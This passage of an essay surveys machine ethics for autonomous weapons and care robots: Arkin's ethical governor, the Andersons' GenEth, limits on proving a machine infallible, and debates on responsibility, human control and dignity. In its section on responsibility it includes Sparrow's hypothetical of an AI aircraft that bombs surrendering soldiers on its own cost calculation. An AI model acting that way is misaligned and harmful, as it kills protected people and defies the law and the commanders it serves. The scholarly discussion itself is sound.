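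The governor also depends on the perception software to recognise when a target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If the software does, the governor blocks the attack and calls friendly forces to take a prisoner, as the law requires.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the governor depends on accurate target identification, which they assume. In 2012 they wrote that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", but they expected machines to surpass people at it eventually. Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* makes a similar assumption. According to Just Security's synopsis, it begins from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technologies exist.

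The governor therefore supports only part of Arkin's forecast that machines can outperform soldiers. It could stop a robot from attacking someone the software has correctly labelled a civilian, which is the kind of crime an angry soldier might commit. It offers much less protection when the software mistakes a civilian for a combatant.

Engineers could put the same kind of rule layer over a more capable machine. The governor checks a proposed action without regard to how the control software chose it, so that software could be a model trained on data. The rules would stay open to inspection even if the model was not. But if a trained model also supplied the labels the rules depend on, the rules would not catch its mistakes.

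### What the simulations tested

Arkin reported to the Army that the project had met all its goals. His group ran the test scenarios in MissionLab, his laboratory's simulation software, and recorded them on video. The tests showed that the governor could block a prohibited attack and search for a less harmful one, and that the adaptor could switch weapons off. The labels were correct in the convoy and funeral scenarios, so neither tested how the governor behaves when perception fails.

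The final report describes no comparison with soldiers. The scenarios also did not test the ethical behavioural control, because their control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In Arkin's 2010 article, keeping a robot's behaviour within ethical limits by design is still an unsolved problem.

Arkin did not claim more than this. He and his co-authors call the adaptor demonstration a "proof of concept only", and in the 2010 article he calls the work very preliminary and says it is too early to tell whether it will succeed. These caveats are a good answer to anyone who objects to the arbitrary numbers, but they also mean that the prototype is not evidence for his conviction that robots will behave more ethically than soldiers.

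Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use the architecture, and that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback". In a 2017 interview with Robohub, he said that his group had developed a version for health care, called the intervening ethical governor.

A comparison with soldiers would have to give the machine and the soldiers the same raw information. If soldiers had to interpret camera footage while the governor received correct labels, the test would not measure how well the machine interprets footage, which the governor itself does not do.

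## Aiming at correct ethical principles, and the doubts about an infallible machine

Arkin's governor can veto a shot, but it does not search for the best action. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, want machines that do. They see the ultimate goal of machine ethics as a machine that follows one or more ideal ethical principles when it decides how to act. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) points out that ethical conduct includes doing good as well as avoiding wrong. A care-home robot might break no prohibition by staying in a corner to charge its battery, but it should leave when a resident in distress asks for a nurse.

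They also want the principle written out. The machine could then justify an action by citing the clause that selected it, and people could trace that clause to the cases it came from.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight authors to critics of the field. In their reply, the Andersons give a reason for aiming this high. They argue that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that designers need not build that bias into a machine. A machine that learned from ethicists' clearest judgements could behave more ethically than most people, and might even serve as a role model. The Andersons also expect machines to do better than people, but as a result of getting the principle right, whereas Arkin aims directly at doing better than people.

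### How GenEth learns a principle

The Andersons start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross's followers offered no general rule for deciding which duty takes priority. The Andersons use their program, GenEth, to try to infer such a rule from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples.

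One of its test problems is whether a car's automated control should take over from a driver who is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The problem involves five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In the first of two cases, the driver is going far too fast for no apparent reason, and in the second, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

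| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reason:** take control | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **No reason:** leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Take control minus leave | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Hospital:** take control | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Hospital:** leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Take control minus leave | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

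The agreed answers are to take control in the first case and to leave the driver alone in the second. GenEth begins with a rule so general that it ranks every action above every other. It then adds minimum conditions until the rule gives the agreed answer in each case and no longer gives the opposite one. From six driving cases it produced five alternative clauses, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. One of them is:

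```
difference on speed limit ≥ 1   and   difference on harm ≥ −1
```

If the driver has no reason for speeding, the differences are 4 and 0, so the car takes control. If the driver is speeding to hospital, they are 2 and −2. The second number is too low and no other clause favours taking control, so the driver stays in control.

If two cases have identical scores but opposite agreed answers, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then find a morally relevant feature that the scores left out, or use a finer scale. This is useful because it forces people to say how the cases differ.

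A rule that fits all six cases can still fail on a seventh. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver does not react, and the car could steer into an empty lane. Taking control does better on collision and harm, and is preferable under two of the rule's clauses. But leaving the driver in control keeps the car in its lane, and is preferable under another clause, which requires only an advantage of at least 1 on staying in lane, whatever the harm. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other, which GenEth treats as a tie, so a car following the rule could drive straight on. One training case had a person in front of the car, but the car could not change lanes, so staying in lane did not conflict with preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine the rule.

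The scores also depend on facts that the machine must get right. In the hospital case, it takes a navigation system set for a hospital as evidence of an emergency, but a nurse late for work might use the same setting. The Andersons avoided some of this difficulty when they put a principle into a small Nao robot that reminds patients to take medicine. A supervisor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop, along with similar figures for the benefit. The robot therefore does not have to predict the medical consequences itself. It raises the relevant scores as time passes, until a reminder becomes the preferable action.

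### Checking the answers with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson devised an "ethical Turing test" to check GenEth's principles. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In the Andersons' version, an ethicist and the machine answer the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, though the Andersons set no specific pass mark.

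Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and most of them did on the other 11.

About 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned. Its rules were built to fit those cases, so these questions tested whether other ethicists shared the project's judgements. Only the remaining 40% tested whether GenEth could extend those judgements to new cases. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 responses, or about 85%. Where a dilemma has only two options, guessing would match about half the time.

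The test also compares GenEth with specialists answering questions on paper, while some other moral Turing tests compare machines with ordinary people. A high score would support the claim that GenEth's principles are sound, but would not show that a machine using them behaves better than a driver or a nurse.

### Restricting the machine to agreed cases

The Andersons do not claim that GenEth can settle every dilemma. They say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently lack a consensus, and in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* they recommend keeping people involved in such cases. They also say critics are wrong to imagine that every dilemma is a matter of life and death. An eldercare robot mostly makes smaller decisions, such as whether to offer help or recharge.

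This is a good reply to anyone who rejects machine ethics because philosophers still argue about killing one person to save five. It would also exclude many decisions in war. Ethicists agree that a robot must not shoot a prisoner, but they have no comparable agreement on how many civilian deaths a military target is worth.

The restriction depends on what counts as consensus. The Andersons count a majority of their five ethicists as consensus, so all 28 dilemmas qualify. If consensus meant unanimity, only 17 would qualify, and a machine would have to leave the other 11 to people. Most of the disagreement was about whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment, a task the Andersons consider unlikely for a machine.

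Hard cases also arise in domains that seem easy. Poulsen and colleagues discuss an elderly person who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons would have the robot weigh the patient's autonomy against the risk of harm, and treat any instructions from the doctor as important. Erica Neely, a philosopher at Ohio Northern University, says the answer depends on the robot's job. A robot that looks after someone's health should probably refuse, but one that serves as an extra pair of hands should fetch the wine. Even for a care robot, she adds, the harm to health might matter little if the patient were dying and the wine were a comfort. Keeping an eldercare robot out of the operating theatre doesn't prevent questions like this, so the robot, or somebody supervising it, has to notice when an ordinary request raises a contested ethical question.

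### Moral disagreement

Lin and colleagues set aside the question of whether a perfectly ethical robot is technically possible. There are at least four reasons to doubt that it is, some much stronger than others.

One doubt about an infallible machine is that people disagree about which answers to ethical questions are correct. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, see no reason to expect any single account of ethically acceptable machines to satisfy every philosopher, let alone the public. An engineer who wanted to test a machine for infallibility would therefore have no agreed set of correct answers to test it against.

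A large survey would not provide one either. The Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected about 40 million answers to dilemmas about whom a driverless car should hit. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, object that such a survey records what most people prefer, and that the majority may be biased. Researchers who tried to improve the sample, for instance by leaving out sadists, would be relying on a moral judgement that did not come from the survey.

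But a question may have a right answer even when people disagree about it, and a machine might happen to give the right answer every time. Nobody could confirm this to everyone's satisfaction, so disagreement undermines any claim to have shown that a machine is infallible.

A deeper problem comes from value pluralism, the view that there are many moral values and that they do not all reduce to one, such as happiness. Cave and colleagues explain that if a single value underlies all the others, there is a total ordering of actions, meaning that any two can be ranked or they tie. If pluralism is true, there may be only a partial ordering, in which some pairs of actions cannot be ranked at all. Respecting a patient's refusal of treatment and saving that patient's life might be such a pair. Cave and colleagues cite Miles Brundage's 2014 article on the limitations of machine ethics, among other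 works, and conclude that a machine cannot resolve such a dilemma because no solution exists.

If so, a machine cannot always make the right decision, as the definition of infallibility requires, because some cases have no right decision, although it cannot make a wrong one in those cases either. Pluralism still allows a more modest definition, on which an infallible machine never chooses an action that is worse than another available one. When judging whether a machine acts more ethically than people, we can leave out the cases that have no right decision.

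Pluralism does give a reason not to hide these choices inside software. Most individuals have limited influence, Cave and colleagues note, whereas one algorithm may run in many machines. Whatever rule of thumb its programmers chose for an irresolvable dilemma would apply in all of them, which the paper calls "value imperialism".

Societies already manage much of this disagreement through courts, votes and public consultation, and people often accept the decisions even when they would have chosen differently. The laws of war, the standard for the 2008 goal, are an example, but they also have gaps.

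### Vague and conflicting rules

Two robots could receive the 2008 report's vague order to minimise collateral damage and be identical except that engineers have set one to accept up to three civilian deaths in an attack on a senior enemy commander and the other to accept up to seven. If both expect five deaths, only the second attacks. A reviewer judging by the order alone could not call either decision wrong.

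An army can remove the vagueness by choosing a number, such as a limit of five deaths. Each robot could then obey that limit perfectly, but its obedience would not show that the limit was right.

A different problem is that rules can conflict even when each one is clear. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to allow one to come to harm. If acting would hurt one person and waiting would allow harm to another, the robot breaks the law whatever it does, and better sensors or reasoning could not prevent this.

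Arkin's governor avoids this by ranking prohibitions above obligations and always allowing the robot to hold its fire. But if a gunman is shooting at refugees and the robot is not certain enough of its target to fire, it would break none of its rules by waiting, even if the refugees died. A test that checked for wrongful restraint as well as wrongful force might count their deaths as an error.

Soldiers also face vague and conflicting orders. Neither a person nor a machine can satisfy every order when orders conflict. When orders are vague, judges can still compare the two fairly by applying the same reading to both. Such orders are therefore a much bigger problem for a demand that machines be perfect than for a comparison with people.

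### What computers cannot calculate

Some researchers have tried to prove that an infallible machine is impossible. Their arguments mostly rely on the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed that no single method can answer this question for every program. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the method would be wrong about that program.

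In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turn this into a moral problem by refining the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In their final version, a robot has two choices, one of them clearly better, and nothing depends on chance. Yet they prove that no algorithm would let the robot work out which choice is better. They admit that the situation is artificial.

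A simpler example shows how such a proof can work. A bomb will explode if a certain program ever stops, and a robot can disarm it only by breaking a bystander's arm. The robot should break the arm if the program will stop, but doing so would be pointless cruelty if the program will run for ever. A robot that chose correctly for every possible program would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible.

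This is the strongest of the four doubts in one respect, because it is a theorem. If "every case" includes every case of this kind, no machine that works by following an algorithm can be infallible. However, the theorem gives very little indication of how often a machine would fail in practice. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many particular programs are easy to judge. The result also depends on the bomb having no deadline. If the bomb could do harm only in the next hour, the robot could in principle settle the question by simulating an hour of the program's run.

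*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues more broadly that such machines cannot determine in advance whether they will find a solution or search indefinitely, and compares the importance of this limit with that of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But an engineer can write a program that always stops. A robot could search for ten seconds and, if it found no acceptable action, hold its fire or call a person. It would sometimes miss the best answer, so it would not be infallible.

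A similar reply applies to a proof, cited by Génova and colleagues, that no general method can decide whether a program will harm people (Alfonseca et al., 2021). The proof rules out a checker that works on every possible program, but engineers don't need one because they can choose designs simple enough to check. Arkin's prototype, for instance, only had to check one proposed attack at a time.

Even a problem that a computer can solve in principle may take too long to solve. Suppose a robot can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps. That gives 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that examined a billion plans a second would need more than 3,000 years to compare them all. Cave and colleagues report the view that such difficulties could lead even a flawless moral reasoner with perfect information to unacceptable conclusions, because it could not predict the effects of its actions in a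 complicated social situation.

A program can still perform well in ordinary cases when the worst case is hard. Most of those 10²⁰ plans would be obviously bad, and a sensible program would discard them in large groups. Génova and colleagues use chess as an example of a game with too many possible moves for a computer to analyse completely, yet chess programs have beaten the best human players for many years without playing perfectly. Being better than people without being perfect is also the standard the 2008 report sets for military robots.

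There is an important difference, though. Everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess. Génova and colleagues stress that a machine can learn to reach a goal only if somebody can say whether it has reached it, and they doubt that this is possible in ethics. They identify three things that any programmed ethics would have to do:

- It must recognise who deserves protection. In war, people use decoys, so a robot might have to tell a child from a machine built to look like one.
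- It must foresee the consequences of an action. If only immediate effects counted, a robot could arrange for its victim to die a week later and escape blame.
- It must value those consequences. A childcare robot would have to compare the pleasure of a sweet with its effects on health and education, and any weights it used to combine them would be rather arbitrary.

These practical difficulties are serious, and a better machine might handle each of them well without being perfect. A soldier at a checkpoint faces all three. But the main claim Génova and colleagues make is that following a code is only part of an ethical life, and that the rest, including the wish to be a good person and the ability to respond to what is new in another human being, cannot be reduced to calculation.

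If Génova and colleagues are right, no machine of this kind will be what Moor calls a full ethical agent, but the goal of building machines that act more ethically than people does not require one. They accept that robots can perhaps learn to do the right thing, and say it is important that robots do.

### How many perfect tests would be enough

Even if engineers somehow built an infallible machine, they would still have to show that it was infallible, and no amount of testing could do that.

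If a machine errs with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

After 100,000 trials without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/100,000, or about one error in 33,000 decisions. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But if an army then used the machine for 10 million decisions, the test would be consistent with as many as 300 errors. Ten times as many perfect trials would cut that number to 30, but no amount of testing would bring the bound to zero.

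The calculation also makes two assumptions that favor the machine. It assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the machine, but a situation that arises once in a million decisions would probably not occur in 100,000 trials. An enemy who studied the machine would look for those rare situations. It also assumes that somebody would notice every error, which requires an agreed answer key, and contested cases don't have one.

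The trials also need to be independent. Suppose the engineers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one 1,000 times, and the machine always responded the same way to the same scenario. They would record 100,000 successes, but only 100 would be independent, so the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3%.

Mathematical proof can sometimes provide guarantees that testing cannot. Engineers might prove that a version of the governor never approves an attack on anything labelled a hospital, whatever the other inputs. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would not cover a hospital that the perception software had labelled a barracks, and it would not show that the rules were correct.

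A better-than-human standard is easier to test than perfection because the machine's error rate only has to fall below the human rate, not to zero. The number of trials needed depends on how often people err. The same arithmetic determines how far a driverless car must travel before a clean record is good evidence that it drives more safely than people do.

### Why fallibility does not settle the comparison

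People have all of these limits too. Armies deploy soldiers even though they disagree about ethics, receive vague orders and cannot calculate every consequence, and even though no examination could prove that a soldier will never commit a crime. In her contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Neely observes that we trust other people because of what they do most of the time, and that anyone who demands perfection from machines will probably never trust them. Requiring infallibility would rule out every machine, including one that had saved thousands of lives.

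The arguments against expecting a perfect machine don't establish how often a particular machine goes wrong. The makers of a robot that shot every third civilian it met could cite the same proofs about computation and the same disagreements among philosophers. Arkin's forecast that robots will behave more lawfully than soldiers therefore needs separate evidence, as does the Andersons' hope that machines will become our moral role models.

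A machine that makes mistakes as often as people do may still not be good enough. Cave and colleagues point out that a small mistake in a system used around the world could do serious damage, because every copy repeats it. People have also learned to predict and manage one another's mistakes, whereas machines may fail in situations that a person would find easy. Ten thousand robots running the same software might all misread the same gesture on the same morning, which ten thousand soldiers would not do. A fair comparison would therefore have to include how errors cluster as well as how many there are.

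## The view that a better record would not be enough

Some philosophers and lawyers would still keep an autonomous weapon out of war if it passed a fair comparison with soldiers, one that counted clustered errors as well as isolated ones. They object that nobody could fairly be held responsible for crimes it caused, or that killing requires human judgement, good reasons or respect for the person killed. If any of these objections is decisive, Arkin could be wrong to recommend such weapons even if he is right about what they can do.

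### Who answers for a machine's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI system. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, asks whom a court should try. He rejects each candidate:

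- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it can also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commander sent the aircraft into action, but if it really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it does.
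- The machine is not a suitable defendant because punishment has to make the offender suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it instead.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths in it. If nobody is, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot learn who killed them and why. Courts also cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepts that an accident may occasionally leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that would typically do so.

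Lin and colleagues raise the question of who would be responsible as an unresolved worry, with candidates ranging from the manufacturer to the field commander to the machine itself. According to Sparrow, the armed forces that want to use autonomous weapons prefer to hold the commander responsible. Armies already do this with artillery, where the officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. Sparrow agrees that the comparison works for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails for one that selects its own targets, because the officer could then go to prison for a decision that someone or something else made.

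Whether that is fair depends on what the court blames the officer for. Suppose trials had shown that the aircraft attacks surrendering troops about once in 10,000 missions. The officer could not foresee which mission would go wrong, but she chose to run the risk, and the court can fairly blame her for that. It would be unfair to convict her of murder, as if she had ordered the attack. If careful trials had shown no sign of the problem, it would be unfair to blame her even for the risk. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which makes officers accept responsibility before a mission, would record their consent but would not help them foresee failures.

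Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear responsibility. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from it. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is clearly responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone not yet competent to use it is negligent, like an adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home.

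That reply works only where deploying the machine was negligent. An army that had thoroughly tested a machine, and found that it broke the law less often than soldiers, might not be negligent. Nobody would then be to blame for the few unlawful killings that remained. Simpson and Müller accept this consequence. They say that if a well-built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, the deaths are tragic but nobody's fault. Sparrow would not accept wrongful killings in war for which nobody is to blame, even if wrongful killings became rarer.

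### Whether lawful killing needs human judgement

Sparrow concedes that having a person approve every attack would temporarily solve the problem he raises. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro wants to make that approval a permanent legal requirement. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about killing from the moral question of whether it should. He argues that it should not, even if its decisions were "measurably better than human performance".

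His argument starts with how much interpretation the law requires. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidelines from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
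2. It causes that harm directly, in one causal step.
3. Its purpose is to help one side in the conflict and hurt another.

A man who fires at soldiers to stop them from unlawfully attacking his family does not meet the third condition, so he remains a civilian. The soldiers' comrades could recognize this only if they understood why he fired.

Asaro argues that some decisions must stay with people however well a machine performs. He compares killing in war to a trial. Due process includes the right to question a rule, and its application to one's own case, before somebody who can understand the objection. A program that replaced judges and juries would destroy that right even if it made fewer mistakes. In the same way, he argues, distinction requires a person to consider the lives an attack might end, as well as sorting fighters from civilians. That makes it more than the hard classification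 problem that an engineer might expect a better machine to solve eventually.

The comparison fits war poorly, though. Soldiers who lawfully ambush a convoy do not give anyone in it a hearing, and a gun crew may shell a position without knowing who is there. Asaro could reply that an officer has at least considered the attack as a whole, but an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for an hour could do the same.

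Asaro's practical proposal is stronger. If a machine can tell civilians from fighters better than people can, he says, it should advise a soldier, who would still decide whether to fire. This would capture much of the benefit Arkin hopes for, but perhaps not all, because soldiers may ignore good advice. If, in 1,000 attacks, the machine alone would wrongly kill two civilians and soldiers with its advice would wrongly kill five, Asaro would still require the soldiers to decide. Someone who judges weapons by their record would see that as three avoidable deaths.

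Asaro also admits that putting a person in the process is not enough. The person needs training, information and time to think, and must be accountable. Someone who presses a button to approve each name on a fast-moving list may be "no better than an automaton". Sparrow expected armies to move toward less human control, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. A rule that required only a human click could therefore leave the decision to the machine in practice.

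### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to killer robots that better technology could not remove. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, they thought existing objections were too contingent. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules for a machine to follow, and that even a machine whose decisions were as good as a person's could not act for the right reasons.

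One of their examples is a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He follows the laws of war scrupulously and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still find something wrong with sending him to fight, despite his clean record. A machine feels no hatred, but it also does not understand why its target may be killed, which makes it more like a sociopath who obeys the rules without caring about them.

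*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, points out that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. It argues that an army should prefer a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons to troops who will probably act for the right ones. This is more persuasive against the example of the racist soldier, whose motive is what troubles us, than against that of the sociopath, who, like the weapon, has no bad motive. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins themselves later wrote, with Michael Skerker, that critics have had difficulty explaining why being killed by a machine should be much worse than being killed by a person.

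Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe their objection as a strong reason against autonomous weapons that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They give the example of a landmine that could recognise civilians and spare them. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose its victims, and it would do so without the right reasons, but it would still be an improvement in one important respect. So a machine that was much better than soldiers could satisfy them, though one that was only slightly better might not.

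### Dignity in war and in policing

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, raised the issue at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, when he was the UN's expert on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017), he asks whether machines can target properly and then whether they should.

On the first question, his view is close to that of the 2008 report. He thinks perfect compliance with the laws of war is too high a standard, and that machines should be compared with people in the same situation. But he would subject autonomous weapons to closer scrutiny than the average soldier receives, partly because military courts tend to be lenient towards fellow soldiers. He also expects machines to meet the legal standard in more and more cases.

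Heyns argues that giving a computer the power of life and death over people violates their rights to life and dignity, even if it would save many lives. The right to life also requires accountability, which he thinks is possible only if somebody had control. He would therefore ban weapons that lack "meaningful human control" and allow the rest.

People can exercise that control without approving each shot. Heyns says that a commander who sends a weapon to a place with no civilians has already applied the rule of distinction, and so has a programmer who gives it a particular person's face to look for. Asaro's rule would forbid both weapons if they then fired without a further human decision, but Heyns might allow them.

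Heyns prefers the term "autonomous weapons" to "lethal autonomous weapons" because police forces might use them too, including with less lethal force. His argument is stronger in policing than in war. In war, he explains, a commander may attack people because of their status, such as membership of an enemy army. Human rights law normally allows the police to use deadly force only against a specific person who poses an immediate lethal threat. A police force that let a machine decide when to use deadly force would give up the attention to the individual that the law requires.

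Sparrow has also come to put more weight on respect, notably in his later article *Robots and Respect*. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to a person, even in war, must be aimed at that person as a subject. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ on this point from weapons that armies already accept. Simpson and Müller give the example of artillery, which kills large numbers of people at a distance, though few now think it especially disrespectful to them. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots as well.

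Their prediction may be right, but it does not answer Heyns, since people can also get used to treatment that violates their dignity. The comparison with artillery is harder for him to answer, because he would have to explain how an officer who orders the shelling of a hillside respects the people on it in a way that an officer who sends a robot there does not.

### Being spared and who decides

One reply to Asaro, Heyns, and Purves and his co-authors is that potential victims may care more about being spared than about who decides. If soldiers patrolling a district would wrongly kill ten villagers in a year and robots would wrongly kill four, the six extra survivors would probably not wish that a person had considered their lives and then shot them. Heyns recognises the force of this reply and says that the question of whether machines could save many lives "will haunt the debate".

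Some people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by humans to a lower risk of being killed by robots. Simpson and Müller compare the horror of being hunted by a robot to some shoppers' dislike of tax, which is so strong that they would pay a higher total price to avoid it. Simpson and Müller expect the aversion to robots to fade, as reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did, but they offer no evidence of what civilians in war zones want.

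The reply also applies only to people whom the machine would spare. An enemy soldier whom a robot lawfully kills does not benefit from its better record with civilians. If using an autonomous weapon against that soldier wrongs him, as Sparrow believes, the lives of the six villagers could outweigh the wrong but would not remove it.

### Simpson and Müller's tolerable level of risk

Simpson and Müller defend some autonomous weapons, but not simply by adding up lives saved. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, because a bridge that could never fail would be too expensive or impossible to build. Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable such a system ought to be. This depends on the cost of building the system, the value of having it, the harm if it fails, and who would bear that harm.

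They apply the same idea to robots that kill. Governments would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the robots only in the conditions for which they were approved. If any of them failed, they would be to blame for the resulting deaths. The required reliability might still allow a robot to attack, say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants. If everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

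The obvious objection is that the attacking country protects its own soldiers by putting foreign civilians at risk without their consent. To test whether that is fair, Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. They add policies G and H to Lenman's E and F.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
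| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F has fewer expected deaths than E, but it makes one million people five times less safe than before to make others safer. Lenman holds that precautions must protect each person affected and that each must have reason to accept the policy, and F fails that test. Under G everyone is safer than before, although some gain more than others. H would be fairer than G, but Simpson and Müller think that nothing like it is available in war. Unlike the army's soldiers, who can stay away from the fighting, the civilians live where it happens.

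They conclude that robots would be like policy G if they met two conditions. First, enemy civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force. Second, that risk must be as low as technology allows. They think robots could meet both conditions in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas, and perhaps when attacking tanks, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

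A robot could beat humans and still fail either condition. The first condition concerns the risk from the whole force, so a robot that made fewer errors per attack could fail it if the army attacked more often. The second could rule out a robot that was better than any soldier if the army could make it safer still. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten in every 100,000 civilians, a robot would kill six, and the same robot with an available sensor would kill three. The second condition would forbid the army to use the robot without the sensor. Simpson and Müller sometimes describe this condition as requiring what is feasible and sometimes what is reasonable, so it is unclear how much the army must pay for the sensor.

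Fairness matters too. Suppose robots halved the risk to people in towns but tripled it for herders, because they mistook the herders' rifles for those of a militia. The average risk might fall, but the herders would be like the unlucky million in policy F. Simpson and Müller treat all enemy civilians as a single group, so their first condition could miss this unfairness, which Lenman's principle would catch. A test based on Lenman's principle would have to report results for different groups of civilians as well as an overall rate.

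### Whether safer wars would be more frequent

The first condition compares a war fought with robots to the same war fought without them. If robots made a government willing to start a war it would otherwise have avoided, the right comparison for civilians would be peace, and almost any robot would make them less safe.

One worry Lin and colleagues list about military robots is that a country that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. More frequent wars could cancel out the benefit of a better record. If robots halved wrongful civilian deaths in each war, but wars of the same size became more than twice as frequent, the total number of wrongful deaths would still rise.

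Lin and colleagues answer that the objection would rule out too much. Battlefield medicine also makes war less harmful to the side that has it, as does anything that brings a quicker victory. If making war easier were enough to condemn a technology, armies would have to give up these things too, and perhaps fight as brutally as possible so that nobody would want to start a war. A country that gave up robots for this reason might also be at a disadvantage against countries that kept them.

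This shows that lowering the burden of war is not enough by itself to condemn a weapon, but it does not show that robots would have only a small effect. Doctors save some wounded soldiers, but a government that sends an army abroad still has to expect some of its soldiers to die. A force made up mostly of robots could remove much of that restraint. Simpson and Müller call the objection serious and leave it unresolved. They add that a government with robots may need less public consent for a war, and that soldiers can refuse to fight in an unjust war, a check that matters less when fewer soldiers are needed. Neither they nor Lin and colleagues estimate how much more frequent wars would become, and a robot's record in battle could not provide that estimate.

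### What states have agreed

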